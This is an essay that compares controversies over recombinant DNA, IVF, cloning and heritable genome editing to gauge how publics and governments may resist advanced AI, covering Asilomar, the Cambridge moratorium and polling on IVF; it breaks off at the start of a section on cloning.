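# What germline editing and enhancement controversies predict about public resistance to advanced AI

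## What is being compared, and what a past controversy can predict

Since the 1970s, new ways of altering or selecting living things have repeatedly drawn protests, calls for a halt and, in some countries, bans. Early in that decade scientists learned to make recombinant DNA, which joins pieces of DNA from different organisms. Test-tube babies, cloning, genetically modified food and the editing of human embryos followed, and each caused controversy. Some of these controversies died down within a few years, but others continue.

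Advanced AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems and the more powerful successors their developers aim to build, now also meets resistance. People on several sides of that argument cite the biological cases as precedents. How much those cases can help predict what publics, governments and researchers will do about AI depends partly on what "resistance" means and partly on some biology, because many of the objections depended on distinctions that a newcomer can easily miss.

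### Editing, enhancing and selecting

A genome is an organism's complete set of DNA. In humans it has about 6 billion base pairs, the chemical units whose order carries genetic information. Genome editing changes that order at a chosen place. The best-known tool is CRISPR-Cas9, which researchers adapted from a bacterial defence against viruses. The glossary of the National Academies' *Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2020) describes its two parts as a short RNA guide, with a sequence of about 20 bases that specifies the target, and Cas9, an enzyme that cuts the DNA there. The cell then repairs the break. It may rejoin the two ends, an error-prone process that can disable a gene, or copy from a template that the researchers supply, which lets them insert a sequence of their choice.

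Two things commonly go wrong. The enzyme may also cut at a sequence that resembles the target (an "off-target" edit), and an embryo may end up with the edit in only some of its cells. Much of the safety argument about editing embryos concerns these two failures, because a child would live with the result and might pass it on.

Somatic editing changes DNA in a patient's body cells, and the change ends with that patient. Heritable genome editing, or germline editing, changes the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos used to start a pregnancy, so that descendants inherit it. The pregnancy is part of the definition because an edited embryo that stays in the laboratory has no descendants. In 2019, prominent scientists and ethicists called for a global moratorium on heritable editing. According to the Hastings Center's *Moratorium on Human Genome Editing*, their proposal covered the creation of children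 from edited embryos, eggs or sperm, but not laboratory research or somatic editing.

Even this boundary is unclear in some cases. Mitochondria, which produce energy in cells, have their own DNA, which children inherit only from their mothers. To help a woman whose mitochondria carry a harmful mutation, doctors can move the chromosomes from her egg into a donor's egg whose own chromosomes have been removed. This doesn't rewrite any DNA, but a daughter born this way will pass on the donor's mitochondria. Britain permits the technique case by case, and in 2020 the National Academies knew of no other approved technology that makes inheritable genetic changes. According to Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a paper for the US National Bioethics Advisory Commission, the same procedure was very likely a crime in Germany in 1997. The prohibitions on germline work dated from a debate about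 gene splicing, and the people who wrote them had not foreseen this use.

Enhancement means altering or selecting traits for purposes beyond preventing or treating disease, but preventive edits can be hard to classify. Suter and Cahn (2022), two law professors, discuss a scheme that puts preventive uses of germline editing in their own category, separate from both remedying disease and enhancement. For example, in 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. The girls had no disease to treat, so under the definition above this was prevention. However, the National Academies' glossary defines enhancement as improvement "beyond a typical or normal level", and the same edit could count as enhancement under that definition because most people have no such resistance.

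Labeling an edit "enhancement" matters politically. In 2017 a National Academies report recommended against editing for enhancement for the time being, while supporting somatic treatments under existing rules. It noted "significant public concern" about enhancement, including uses that were not possible, such as raising intelligence, according to Technology Networks' *With Stringent Oversight, Heritable Germline Editing Could Be Allowed*.

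Embryo selection does not change an embryo's DNA. A clinic fertilises several eggs outside the body (in vitro fertilisation, or IVF) and reads the DNA of one or a few cells from each embryo, and the parents choose which embryo to use. They can choose only among the combinations that their own eggs and sperm produced, whereas an editor could in principle add a sequence that neither parent carries. Genetic testing has detected extra chromosomes and single-gene diseases such as sickle cell anaemia for decades. *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* (Porneso, 2026) describes how American start-ups now want to extend it much further, and professional organisations have called their promises of smarter and healthier children premature. One of these companies, Nucleus Genomics, says it can screen embryos for about 2,000 hereditary diseases and also predict height, eye colour and even intelligence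 (CBS News, *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents*, December 2026). Parents who want enhancement can therefore already buy embryo screening for it, whether or not the predictions are accurate.

Heritable editing is not on sale in the United States, where regulations prohibit editing embryos that could become babies (NPR, 2025), but entrepreneurs are preparing for it. According to Undark (2026), Cathy Tie announced a company for this purpose in 2025, said that it closed in March 2026 over "co-founder conflict", and then launched another, Origin Genomics. Stein (2026) reported in September, in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*, that the new company hopes to prove that the benefits of editing disease-causing genes in embryos outweigh the risks.

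### Moratoria, bans and self-regulation

A moratorium is a temporary halt, voluntary or legal, with an end date or conditions for ending it. A ban is a prohibition meant to be permanent. In practice the two can be hard to tell apart. Cook-Deegan observes that in science policy "moratorium" sometimes means "a ban I don't want to call a ban". For example, Congress's limits on federal money for embryo and fetal research came up for renewal only because funding laws do, and Cook-Deegan thinks Congress plainly intended them to last.

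The wording of a restriction can also make it easier to lift. The American committee that reviewed gene therapy experiments stated that it would "not at present entertain" germline proposals. This amounted to a ban for ten years, but the committee could have ended it with an announcement. Germany had made the same work a criminal offence, so any exception there would have needed an act of parliament.

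Who imposes the halt matters too. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a RAND report (Vermeer, 2024), cites Valerie Bonham's *Moratoria in Scientific Research* (2021), which distinguishes halts imposed by legislation, by other government policy and by the scientific community. The United States has had all three kinds. In 1974 Congress barred most research on living fetuses, before or after an abortion, until a new national commission had made its recommendations. In the same decade scientists voluntarily stopped certain recombinant DNA experiments.

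A halt through government policy can come about almost by neglect. US rules required an Ethics Advisory Board to review any IVF research before it could receive federal money. The board stopped operating in 1980 and nobody replaced it, which blocked the funding. IVF research continued in private centres, paid for by patients' fees and donations, so the loss of federal funding should not be counted as a successful halt to the technology. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded in 1988 that the government had given up its most direct means of influencing the field.

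Expert self-regulation means limits that researchers or companies set on their own work without being legally required to. Dratwa and Prainsack's *Scientists call for a moratorium on heritable genome editing* contrasts Israel's moratorium on reproductive cloning, which is law, with a promise by British insurers about the use of genetic test results, which the insurers could revoke at any time. The insurers are a useful precedent for AI because the parties promising restraint there are also often companies. These companies have investors and competitors, so the term "the scientific community" doesn't fit them well.

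Dratwa and Prainsack object that voluntary pledges of this kind come with little public accountability. Other critics think governments are too quick to call a halt. In *Moratoria and Innovation in the Reproductive Sciences*, Spivak, Cohen and Adashi (2018) argue that policymakers around the world have often overreacted to breakthroughs, turning to a pause or ban when discussion or time-limited oversight would have been enough.

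Scholars also disagree about what moratoria are for. Dratwa and Prainsack think they tend to suit technologies that nobody objects to in principle, where people need time to work out safe uses or decide what to prohibit. Parson and a co-author, writing about climate engineering, describe some moratoria that manage risk, some that arise from conflicts of principle, and others that serve as bargaining tools. They expect a moratorium's purpose to affect its timing, its scope, who takes part and what ends it. If they are right, it makes little sense to ask whether moratoria work without asking what a particular one was supposed to do.

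### Three things called resistance

"Resistance" can mean disapproval in opinion polls, organised opposition (such as protests, campaigns and lawsuits), or binding restrictions enforced by penalties. Forecasts about AI often confuse these meanings, as if a hostile poll led to a movement and a movement to a law.

Disapproval in a poll is a much weaker reason to expect a national law than street protests and a series of bills, and even those failed to produce one for recombinant DNA research in the United States. On 7 March 1977, protesters broke into a meeting on the research at the National Academy of Sciences in Washington, chanting "We shall not be cloned". Members of Congress had already introduced two bills to regulate the research, and fourteen more followed over the next few years. According to Cook-Deegan, nearly everyone assumed that a law would pass, and the argument was about what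 it would contain. Congress never passed one. Some local governments restricted the research, and scientists mostly followed guidelines from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research. Those who followed them included many privately funded scientists whom the guidelines did not bind.

The scientists' own pause came first, and the protests came after it had ended, though one might assume the reverse.

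Another problem with polls is that people's answers depend on how concrete the question is. Dolan (2026), in *Public treats risks for low intelligence and heart disease similarly*, reports on a study of 1,467 Americans. When asked in general terms, people favoured screening embryos for disease over screening them for traits like intelligence. When they had to pick between two embryos, they avoided a high risk of low IQ almost as strongly as a high risk of heart disease, and 61% were willing to screen for non-medical traits. Because this was a survey, it does not show what the same people would do as patients, but it does suggest that people's general statements of principle are a poor guide even to how they answer more specific questions.

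### Questions for each case, and why these cases

Episodes this different are comparable only if each one faces the same questions:

- Who objected, and on what grounds?
- What set the objection off?
- Who imposed a halt, if anyone did?
- How long did the halt hold?
- Who stood to gain from the technology?
- What ended the dispute, if it has ended?

The grounds of an objection matter because evidence can answer only some objections. Some people say a technology should be prohibited whatever its risks and benefits, a position called consequence-insensitive opposition. Better safety data gives them no reason to change their minds. Cook-Deegan saw something close to this contrast between two American disputes. The fear that recombinant microbes might escape and cause disease could be tested, and it had diminished by the early 1980s. The fight over fetal research centered on the moral standing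 of the fetus, which no experiment could settle, and it kept coming back to Congress.

A trigger event is a single event that turns diffuse unease into organised opposition or official action. Press accounts of research on tissue from aborted fetuses did this in the 1970s, leading to street protests in Washington and the 1974 moratorium. Without a record of such triggers, it is hard to tell whether the public does not mind or has not yet had occasion to object.

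A halt requires little sacrifice when nobody badly wants what it stops. Larger rewards increase both the temptation to break a rule and the number of people with a reason to argue against it. In 1997 Cook-Deegan could hardly imagine an urgent medical reason to clone a person. Laboratories racing to clone mammalian genes twenty years earlier had much to gain, and Cook-Deegan suspected that heavier or less flexible guidelines would have led to more violations than the two on record.

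Vermeer compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet and encryption as well as with genetics. One reason to look at the biological disputes is that people in AI already use them as precedents. Vermeer notes that calls to suspend some AI research parallel the earlier calls to suspend genetic engineering experiments. The two fields are also similar in that researchers themselves have often pointed out the dangers, private companies lead development, and investors expect enormous benefits. However, geneticists agreed more about the risks than AI researchers do.

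Opposition to recombinant DNA research and IVF largely faded, while opposition to human reproductive cloning and heritable editing has lasted. The cases include both kinds, because leaving out the lasting disputes would make resistance look like a phase that every technology passes through.

The cases are few, though, and not independent of one another. The biologist David Baltimore opened the 1975 conference on recombinant DNA at Asilomar, California, and Paul Berg was one of its central figures. Forty years later, both were among the 18 authors who urged scientists to "strongly discourage" clinical attempts at germline modification, according to Stanford Law School's *Of Science, CRISPR-Cas9, and Asilomar* (2015). Berg also signed the 2019 call for a moratorium. Some of the biologists who asked for restraint over embryo editing were therefore following a precedent they had set themselves.

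## Recombinant DNA: the scientists' pause, the Asilomar conference and the Cambridge city council

The recombinant DNA dispute has become a well-known model of how scientists might handle the dangers of their own work. It began in 1971 with an experiment at Stanford University that its planners never finished.

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to study how genes work in mammals by using SV40, a monkey virus, to carry a bacterial gene into mammalian cells. Janet Mertz, a graduate student in his laboratory, thought of putting the virus's genes into the bacterium *E. coli* instead, which would copy them as it multiplied. But SV40 caused tumours in hamsters, and *E. coli* lives in the human gut. Mertz described the idea on a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, and it alarmed one of her teachers, Robert Pollack. If the bacteria escaped and the viral genes caused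 cancer in people, the cancer might spread like an infection.

Pollack telephoned Berg, who at first found the complaint outrageous but then asked friends and colleagues what they thought. In a recording in the Science History Institute's *Science, Interrupted* (2025), Berg says he would have accepted the risk for himself but doubted he had the right to accept it for the people who worked around him. By the end of 1971 he had stopped the experiment.

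Some of the evidence on SV40 was already reassuring. Several million people had received early polio vaccine that accidentally contained the virus. In January 1973 Berg gathered about 100 scientists at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast, to discuss tumour viruses. The information they had on the vaccine recipients did not suggest any change in cancer rates, according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991). This history is detailed but hardly neutral, since Donald Fredrickson ran the NIH from 1975 to 1981 and was responsible for its rules on recombinant DNA research.

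Fredrickson also records an early attempt at voluntary restraint that went badly. Andrew Lewis, a young NIH virologist, worked with self-replicating hybrids of SV40 and a respiratory virus, and wanted anyone who received samples to agree to take precautions. James Watson, co-discoverer of DNA's structure and by then director of Cold Spring Harbor, responded by listing ways to force Lewis to hand over the samples. The NIH eventually adopted Lewis's agreement, but some researchers who signed it didn't keep to it.

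The technique became much easier in 1972, when researchers found that an enzyme called EcoRI leaves "sticky" ends when it cuts DNA, and that these ends join to any other DNA cut the same way. Mertz recalls that recombinant DNA went from something probably only Stanford could make to a possible school science project. Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen used the enzyme to join two plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria copy and can pass to one another, and put the result into *E. coli*. When Boyer described this at a scientific meeting in New Hampshire in June 1973, someone called out that they could now combine any DNA. Before leaving, the participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and to publish their request.

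### The 1974 letter

The Academy turned to Berg, who met six other scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in April 1974. By then, according to Time's *Doomsday*, some people requesting plasmids were planning the same kind of tumour-virus experiment that Berg had given up. If the group had done no more than call a conference, those experiments might have gone ahead before it met.

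That July, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to put off two types of experiment until someone had evaluated the hazards or found ways to contain them:

- giving bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, that they did not already have;
- joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself.

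They asked colleagues to think carefully before putting other animal DNA into bacteria. They also asked the NIH to set up an advisory committee to study the risks and write guidelines, and they called for an international meeting early in 1975. They acknowledged that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

Eleven scientists signed the letter, including some whose own research it could restrict. Cohen had asked to join Berg's committee, but Berg had reportedly turned him down. When Cohen learned that the committee included no plasmid experts, he worried that it would restrict his field and threatened to write a separate letter with Boyer. Berg then invited both to sign his letter.

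### Four days at Asilomar

About 150 scientists, 60 of them from outside the United States, met at Asilomar from 24 to 27 February 1975. Berg had the final say on whom to invite. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they file no stories until the conference ended.

The participants disagreed sharply about how strict to be. One working group proposed extensive restrictions on plasmid experiments. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with epidemics of intestinal infection, asked the group's members to raise their hands if they had handled organisms that could cause such an epidemic. They admitted that they probably had too little experience. Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, now wanted the pause to end without such restrictions. Maxine Singer, one of the organisers, asked him what had changed in six months.

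Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, helped to break the deadlock by promoting what he called biological containment, which meant altering the bacteria and plasmids so that they could not survive outside the laboratory. An escape would then matter much less. Lewis, the NIH virologist, had already dissented from his working group's report because he wanted experiments with animal viruses to wait for safer carriers of this kind. A day later the group changed its report to endorse both physical and biological containment.

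On the last evening, a panel of lawyers spoke. Roger Dworkin, a law professor, explained how courts might hold scientists liable for injuries, and suggested that the secretary of labor might end up with authority over their experiments. Fredrickson writes that this made the scientists more determined to show that they could finish what they had begun. The organisers worked through the night on a statement, and Berg had until noon to win agreement to it.

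Berg had hoped to avoid formal votes, but Brenner forced one on whether work should resume with safeguards. An overwhelming majority voted yes. Only four or five people then voted against the statement as a whole, among them Watson, Cohen and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg. Cohen protested that he couldn't support a statement without seeing its wording.

People may have agreed less than the vote suggested. Anderson later said he voted yes because he hadn't had time to consider all the issues. In *The Asilomar Conference*, a case study for the AI safety group Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Grace (2015) reports a claim, based on accounts by Cohen and Boyer, that the atmosphere made some scientists afraid to vote as they believed.

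### Matching containment to risk

The final statement appeared that June. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, started from the principle that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. They defined four levels:

| Level | When to use it | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Scientists can assess the hazards accurately and expect them to be slight | No eating, drinking or smoking; laboratory coats; prompt disinfection |
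| Low | The experiment makes a new kind of organism, but the evidence suggests it will be no more harmful than the original | No pipetting by mouth; entry for laboratory staff only; safety cabinets for work that creates aerosols |
| Moderate | The new organism might cause significant disease or ecological disruption | Gloves; lower air pressure inside the laboratory; bacteria and plasmids that grow poorly outside it |
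| High | The consequences of an escape could be severe | Airlocks; showers on leaving; treatment of air and waste; rigorously tested bacteria and plasmids that grow only in the laboratory |

They then assigned experiments to these levels. Joining DNA from bacteria that exchange genes in nature usually required only minimal containment, while DNA from species that do not exchange genes required at least the low level. DNA from mammals and birds required moderate containment and weakened bacteria, because it was more likely to contain hidden viruses that could infect people.

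Scientists were to defer three kinds of experiment: cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than 10 litres of a culture that could make harmful products. The tumour-virus experiments that had started the affair were not on this list. Scientists could do most of them at moderate containment, but only in bacteria that demonstrably grew poorly outside the laboratory. Researchers were still developing those bacteria, so much of this work had to wait, and anyone who wanted to do it had a reason to help develop them.

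Berg and colleagues wanted protection to be strictest at the beginning, and asked scientists to revise the scheme as methods improved and knowledge of the risks grew.

The NIH's new advisory committee adopted the provisional statement as interim rules within a day of the conference, and the agency released full guidelines on 23 June 1976. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, the guidelines graded physical and biological containment separately. The physical scale began at P1, which meant standard good practice. P3 required keeping the laboratory at lower air pressure than its surroundings, and P4 required the airlocks and showers used for the most dangerous known pathogens. On the biological scale, EK1 was the ordinary laboratory strain of *E. coli*. EK2 was a strain so weakened that only about one bacterium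 in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory, and EK3 also required researchers to test the strain's safety by feeding it to animals.

### Why the pause held

Cook-Deegan knows of no violation of the voluntary pause, and Grace concludes that everyone observed it. Several things made this easier. The pause lasted only about seven months, and scientists knew that a conference would reconsider it. It covered only two types of experiment, a list the committee had kept short partly so that others would accept it. The field was also small. Martin Rees, the British astronomer, suspects that this helped, and that stronger competition and commercial pressure would make such a consensus harder to reach today.

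Money and law explain why scientists followed the later rules better than they explain the pause. The NIH paid for most of this research and made its guidelines a condition of funding, but nobody in the United States enforced the 1974 pause. In France, a government research agency did impose a similar halt when it reviewed grants that summer. The lawyers' warnings about liability came at the end of the conference, seven months after the pause began, so they help explain why the scientists agreed on rules but not why they had stopped work. Fear of legislation may have mattered earlier, since many of the scientists wanted to avoid regulation by outsiders.

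The rules had to hold for years while the rewards for research grew. The first known breach came in early 1977, when researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who were racing to clone the rat insulin gene, used a plasmid that the NIH's committee had approved but its director had not yet certified. Cook-Deegan believes the breach was inadvertent at first, because Axel Ullrich, who cloned the gene, apparently didn't know the difference between approval and certification. Ullrich later destroyed the bacteria and repeated the work with a certified plasmid, which was technically inferior and less safe. The laboratory's leaders announced their success in May without mentioning the breach, and a reporter for *Science* revealed it in September.

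### What the agenda left out

The organisers of the 1975 conference excluded biological weapons and the genetic engineering of humans from the agenda. One working group nevertheless warned about military uses and recommended a treaty to ban them.

Scientists had raised both subjects before. In 1969 Harvard researcher Jonathan Beckwith, whose team had just isolated a single gene from a bacterium, held a press conference with his colleague James Shapiro to denounce their own achievement. They warned of eugenics and what we now call designer babies. According to the Science History Institute, some scientists were angry and others amused.

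Berg and David Baltimore, another organiser, defend the narrow agenda. Both told Grace that the conference succeeded largely because it kept to scientific questions. They think such a meeting would not suit a dispute like the one over stem cells, where the disagreement is not about science.

The guest list was narrow too. Sheldon Krimsky, who wrote a history of the controversy, thinks the organisers should have looked for experts in infectious disease and medical microbiology and contacted environmental and occupational health groups. But he admits they would then have risked losing control of the issues. Philippe Kourilsky, a French participant, regretted that there were no ecologists "with a global point of view".

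Science for the People, a group of activist scientists that included Beckwith, argued in an open letter to the conference that molecular biologists could not regulate this research wisely on their own, and that the pause should continue until the public had more say. Participants received copies but never formally discussed the letter. Berg had invited Beckwith, who did not attend.

The issue of human genetic engineering returned within a few years. In June 1980 the general secretaries of the main Protestant, Catholic and Jewish organisations in the United States wrote to President Carter. They complained that no government body was overseeing genetic engineering adequately, and warned of people who would be tempted to "play God".

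A month later Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into two patients with an inherited blood disease, one in Israel and one in Italy. He deliberately broke American rules, and afterwards resigned as a department head and lost several grants. The NIH's recombinant DNA committee, which Asilomar's organisers had helped to create, had begun with laboratory hazards. Cline's case led it to start reviewing proposals for human gene therapy, a subject the organisers had excluded from the conference.

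### Cambridge holds its own inquiry

Harvard planned to build a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. On 8 June 1976 the cover of the *Boston Phoenix* warned of "Biohazards at Harvard", and the city's mayor, Alfred Vellucci, called a public hearing. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* reports that Vellucci already disliked the university and had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard as a parking lot. The trigger event was a newspaper story about a planned building. Nobody had been hurt, and the scientists' own warnings had been public for two years.

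The hearing took place on 23 June, the day the NIH released its guidelines. Vellucci told the scientists to "refrain from using the alphabet", because most people in the room were laypeople who would not understand abbreviations. MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1978), a film of the hearing, lists the panel, which included Singer for the NIH and Jonathan King, an MIT biologist who had signed the open letter to Asilomar. Berg (1976) wrote to the council as one of the first scientists to raise the alarm, and predicted far-reaching benefits from the research.

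In July the council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium. According to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, the moratorium covered only experiments that needed P3 or P4 containment. The council later voted unanimously to extend it, and it lasted into early 1977.

The council also asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to set up a review board. He chose local residents, including a structural engineer, a former mayor, a public health nurse and a nun who was secretary to a hospital's board. The board also had two doctors: the city's health commissioner, who chaired it, and a specialist in infectious diseases. In the City of Cambridge's 1976 letter announcing the members, Sullivan explained that a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens would have turned into a contest for the neutrals. He had also rejected a panel of scientists, because scientists were the ones disagreeing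 and, in his view, few of them had open minds.

The board heard roughly 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours. It decided unanimously that the research could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's. On 7 February 1977 the council voted 9–0 to make almost all of the board's recommendations law.

The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) required every P3 experiment to use bacteria weakened to at least the EK2 standard. Laboratories had to try to detect whether these bacteria were surviving in their workers' intestines. Each institution's safety committee had to include a community member with no ties to the institution. The ordinance banned experiments that needed more than P3 and EK2 containment, and violators faced a fine of $200 a day and possible closure.

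Vellucci had proposed a complete ban, which failed. He then voted for the ordinance but filed an affidavit recording his opposition, Dalton reported in *City Council Approves DNA Research*. Another councillor, Barbara Ackerman, thought the research was worthwhile and doubted that the city could stop it. She said scientists would do it "in their basements in Belmont", a nearby town.

The Harvard Crimson reported that George Wald and Matthew Meselson, two Harvard professors who had taken opposite sides in a debate about the planned laboratory in front of 500 people, both praised the board's work.

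But Sullivan had asked the board only whether P3 research might harm public health. Walter Gilbert, a Harvard scientist who took part in the debate, remembers that some people thought moving genes between species violated God's law. This objection is close to consequence-insensitive opposition. The unanimous vote settled the city's policy, but it is little evidence of whether people with that objection had changed their minds.

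### The bills fail and the rules loosen

Berkeley and San Diego also tried to regulate the research, and universities could have faced different rules in every city. The Harvard Crimson reported that Harvard therefore lobbied hard to have the bills in Congress include a clause making federal standards override local ones. Opponents said the clause would leave local governments too little power.

None of the sixteen bills passed, and the case for them had weakened. In 1977 a scientific conference in Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that there was no serious risk of the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* turning into a dangerous gut pathogen. Researchers were also starting to clone medically useful genes such as the one for insulin, and some scientists cited this progress in arguing that legislation was unnecessary. Berg believes the prospect of commercial products made people lose interest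 in a ban.

The NIH first relaxed its rules substantially at the end of 1978, nearly four years after the conference. Grace found that by 2015 the rules placed few constraints on research. Companies followed the guidelines more rigorously than most universities did, because they had strong incentives to comply and more money to spend on safety. Many people had expected companies to ignore the guidelines.

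This did not satisfy everyone. In 1981, residents at a Boston hearing on a planned gene-splicing facility called Harvard's researchers "puppets of the profit motive", according to The Harvard Crimson. By then, Cambridge was considering making the NIH's rules binding on companies.

### Foresight or control

Berg regarded the episode as a success. He thought scientists had earned public trust by drawing attention to the dangers of their own work, and that a standard set of rules had helped research move forward safely. Critics, drawing heavily on Krimsky, argue that a small group kept control of the problem by defining it as a technical one that the group could solve on its own.

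The harms the scientists feared did not occur. Grace reports wide agreement that the research turned out to be fairly safe, leaving aside deliberate misuse. So the pause probably did not prevent a disaster. It may still have been reasonable, since an unlikely catastrophe can justify precautions. Scientists still disagree about whether they should have known in 1975 that the research was fairly safe.

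It is harder to say whether the precautions would have worked if the danger had been real. Grace thinks better laboratory practice, a lasting benefit of the conference, would have helped, but the weakened *E. coli* turned out to be hardier than its designers believed. Grace is also unsure that scientists so keen to continue their work would have stopped a large part of it merely because they suspected a moderate risk. Pollack, who made the original telephone call to Berg, has said he would probably have rationalised his worries away if they had concerned his own experiments.

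The claim about public trust is only partly right. Cambridge held its hearings sixteen months after the Asilomar conference, and Fredrickson describes about five years of recriminations, but Congress did leave the NIH in charge.

There is also good evidence for the critics' view. Avoiding outside regulation was an important motive for many participants at Asilomar. The organisers edited the statement after the vote and refused to publish one working group's disagreement at length. But the same scientists had published their fears in a leading journal, let journalists into the meeting and asked a government agency to write guidelines. Their openness may have been partly meant to prevent legislation, but it also gave outsiders the information they needed to object.

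Cambridge provides a rough test of how much self-interest distorted the scientists' judgement. Its review board had no experiments to protect, and after about 100 hours of work it arrived at nearly the same safety rules as the scientists. I take this as evidence that the scientists' rules were reasonable.

It is weaker evidence about their choice of agenda, because the city asked the board a similarly narrow question. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who worked on recombinant DNA from its early days, told The Harvard Crimson that the fear was both "overblown and under blown". He thought people worried about accidental release and ignored bioterrorism.

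In February 2025, fifty years after the conference, the Science History Institute asked some of those involved to look back. Mertz remembered being excited about the project that Berg stopped. She found the decision "a little distressing" and, as a graduate student, had no say in it. Matthew Cobb, a zoologist who has written a history of genetic engineering, argued that every new step in science should begin with the question of whether it is the right thing to do.

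Grace studied Asilomar for lessons about AI and found that the biggest difference between the two cases was timing. The biologists were dealing with experiments they could already do, whereas most work on AI safety in 2015 concerned dangers that people expected at least fifteen years later. Eminent biologists had also led the call for caution, while AI researchers rarely called for it in 2015. They have since become more vocal, and some agreed on a set of AI principles at Asilomar in 2017.

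Berg drew a different lesson, that publicly funded scientists with concerns about their research should find common cause with the public before companies become involved. In 1975 only a few companies were interested in recombinant DNA, but companies already lead AI research.

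## IVF, cloning and embryo selection: objections that faded and objections that lasted

Robert Edwards, a physiologist at Cambridge University, reported in 1969 that his team had fertilised human eggs outside the body. He and Patrick Steptoe, a gynaecologist in Oldham, near Manchester, spent most of the next decade trying to turn this into a treatment for women with blocked fallopian tubes.

### IVF before and after Louise Brown

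Many people objected to IVF, for different reasons. Leon Kass, an American physician and ethicist, argued in 1971 that doctors could not find out whether IVF was safe without experimenting on a child who had not consented. The same year, James Watson, who later wanted fewer restrictions on recombinant DNA, warned Edwards that there would be mistakes and that Edwards would have to accept infanticide. He also thought IVF would lead to human cloning. Catholic leaders objected to separating conception from sex and to discarding embryos. In a 1969 Harris poll, most Americans thought producing test-tube babies was "against God's will", according to Reason's *From Yuck to Yippee*.

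Early IVF research received little public funding. Britain's Medical Research Council refused to fund Edwards and Steptoe, so they relied on private money, much of it from Lillian Lincoln Howell, a Californian heiress. *From “Frankenstein” to Families*, a history of IVF, reports that their first patients had to keep the treatment secret and that the hospital received a bomb threat.

In the United States, Congress considered outlawing IVF but only restricted federal funding for it. In 1979, the Ethics Advisory Board found IVF research acceptable under certain conditions, but the government never acted on its advice. The board lapsed in 1980, which in practice blocked IVF grants because they needed its approval. The Conversation's *Scared of CRISPR?* instead traces the funding halt to the 1974 moratorium. Congress dropped the approval requirement in 1993, but since 1996 it has barred federal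 money for research that creates or destroys human embryos. Zimmer (2026) reported in The New York Times that the federal government still did not fund such studies in June 2026.

Louise Brown was born healthy in Oldham on 25 July 1978. Gallup telephoned 2,684 American adults between 4 and 7 August. Kiefer, in *The Birth of In Vitro Fertilization*, reports that 93% had heard about the birth. Gallup asked whether they opposed IVF because it was "not natural" or favoured it because it would let couples have a child they could not otherwise have. 60% favoured it and 28% opposed it. When asked about themselves, 53% said they would use it if they needed to and 36% said they would not.

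Advocates of new reproductive technologies often cite these polls to show that people get used to them. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Happy Birthday Louise* calls this a rewriting of history, arguing that the public was fascinated by the birth and approved of it from the start. Both sides have a stake in the answer, since Reason, a libertarian magazine, favours these technologies and the Center campaigns against designer babies.

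The polls can't show whether people changed their minds about IVF between 1969 and 1978, because Harris and Gallup asked different questions. Harris asked about God's will when IVF was hypothetical, and Gallup's question included the case for helping infertile couples. Some people probably did change their minds, but others may have disapproved in the abstract all along and still wanted the Browns to have their baby.

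Later figures suggest that support for IVF rose slowly, at most. *Community attitudes to assisted reproductive technology* reports that Australian support for IVF for infertile married couples grew from 77% in 1981 to 86% in 2001. Live Action, an anti-abortion group, reported that 59% of 1,000 American adults surveyed in 2025 had a favourable opinion of IVF, almost the same as Gallup's figure from 1978.

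Even if opinion moved less than people often assume, the dispute itself changed a great deal, and it happened in stages.

The birth weakened the safety objection first. Kass and Watson had argued that nobody should try IVF, and now someone had succeeded, though one birth was little evidence of the size of the risk. Later births supplied more. Kiefer counted more than a million IVF babies by 2003, and the geneticist Fyodor Urnov told Zimmer that doctors had used the technique safely some 15 million times since 1978.

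The Browns were also sympathetic users of IVF. They were married, had tried for nine years to have a child, and used their own egg and sperm. Anyone who wanted a ban now had to justify leaving couples like them childless. Hundreds of such couples wrote to the Oldham team.

Private clinics then offered IVF without government help. Opponents tried to stop the first American clinic, in Norfolk, Virginia, at public hearings in 1979. It opened the next year, and its first baby was born in December 1981. Each new clinic added doctors, parents and eventually grown children who had reason to defend IVF.

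Another lasting effect of the loss of federal funding was that the United States never set up an authority to license IVF and embryo research. Britain created one in a 1990 law that allowed both. This difference matters for the embryo-screening companies discussed below.

The objection to destroying embryos has lasted. In February 2024 the Alabama Supreme Court ruled that frozen embryos count as children under the state's wrongful-death law, and several clinics stopped treating patients. Within three weeks the state's Republican-controlled legislature passed a law to protect the clinics. Many of its members opposed abortion but were unwilling to be blamed for ending IVF.

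### Cloning: a ban before anyone had a reason to fight it

In February 1997 scientists at the Roslin Institute, near Edinburgh, announced that they had cloned an adult sheep. They had removed the chromosomes from sheep eggs and fused each egg with a cell from a ewe's udder. Out of 277 attempts they got one lamb, Dolly.

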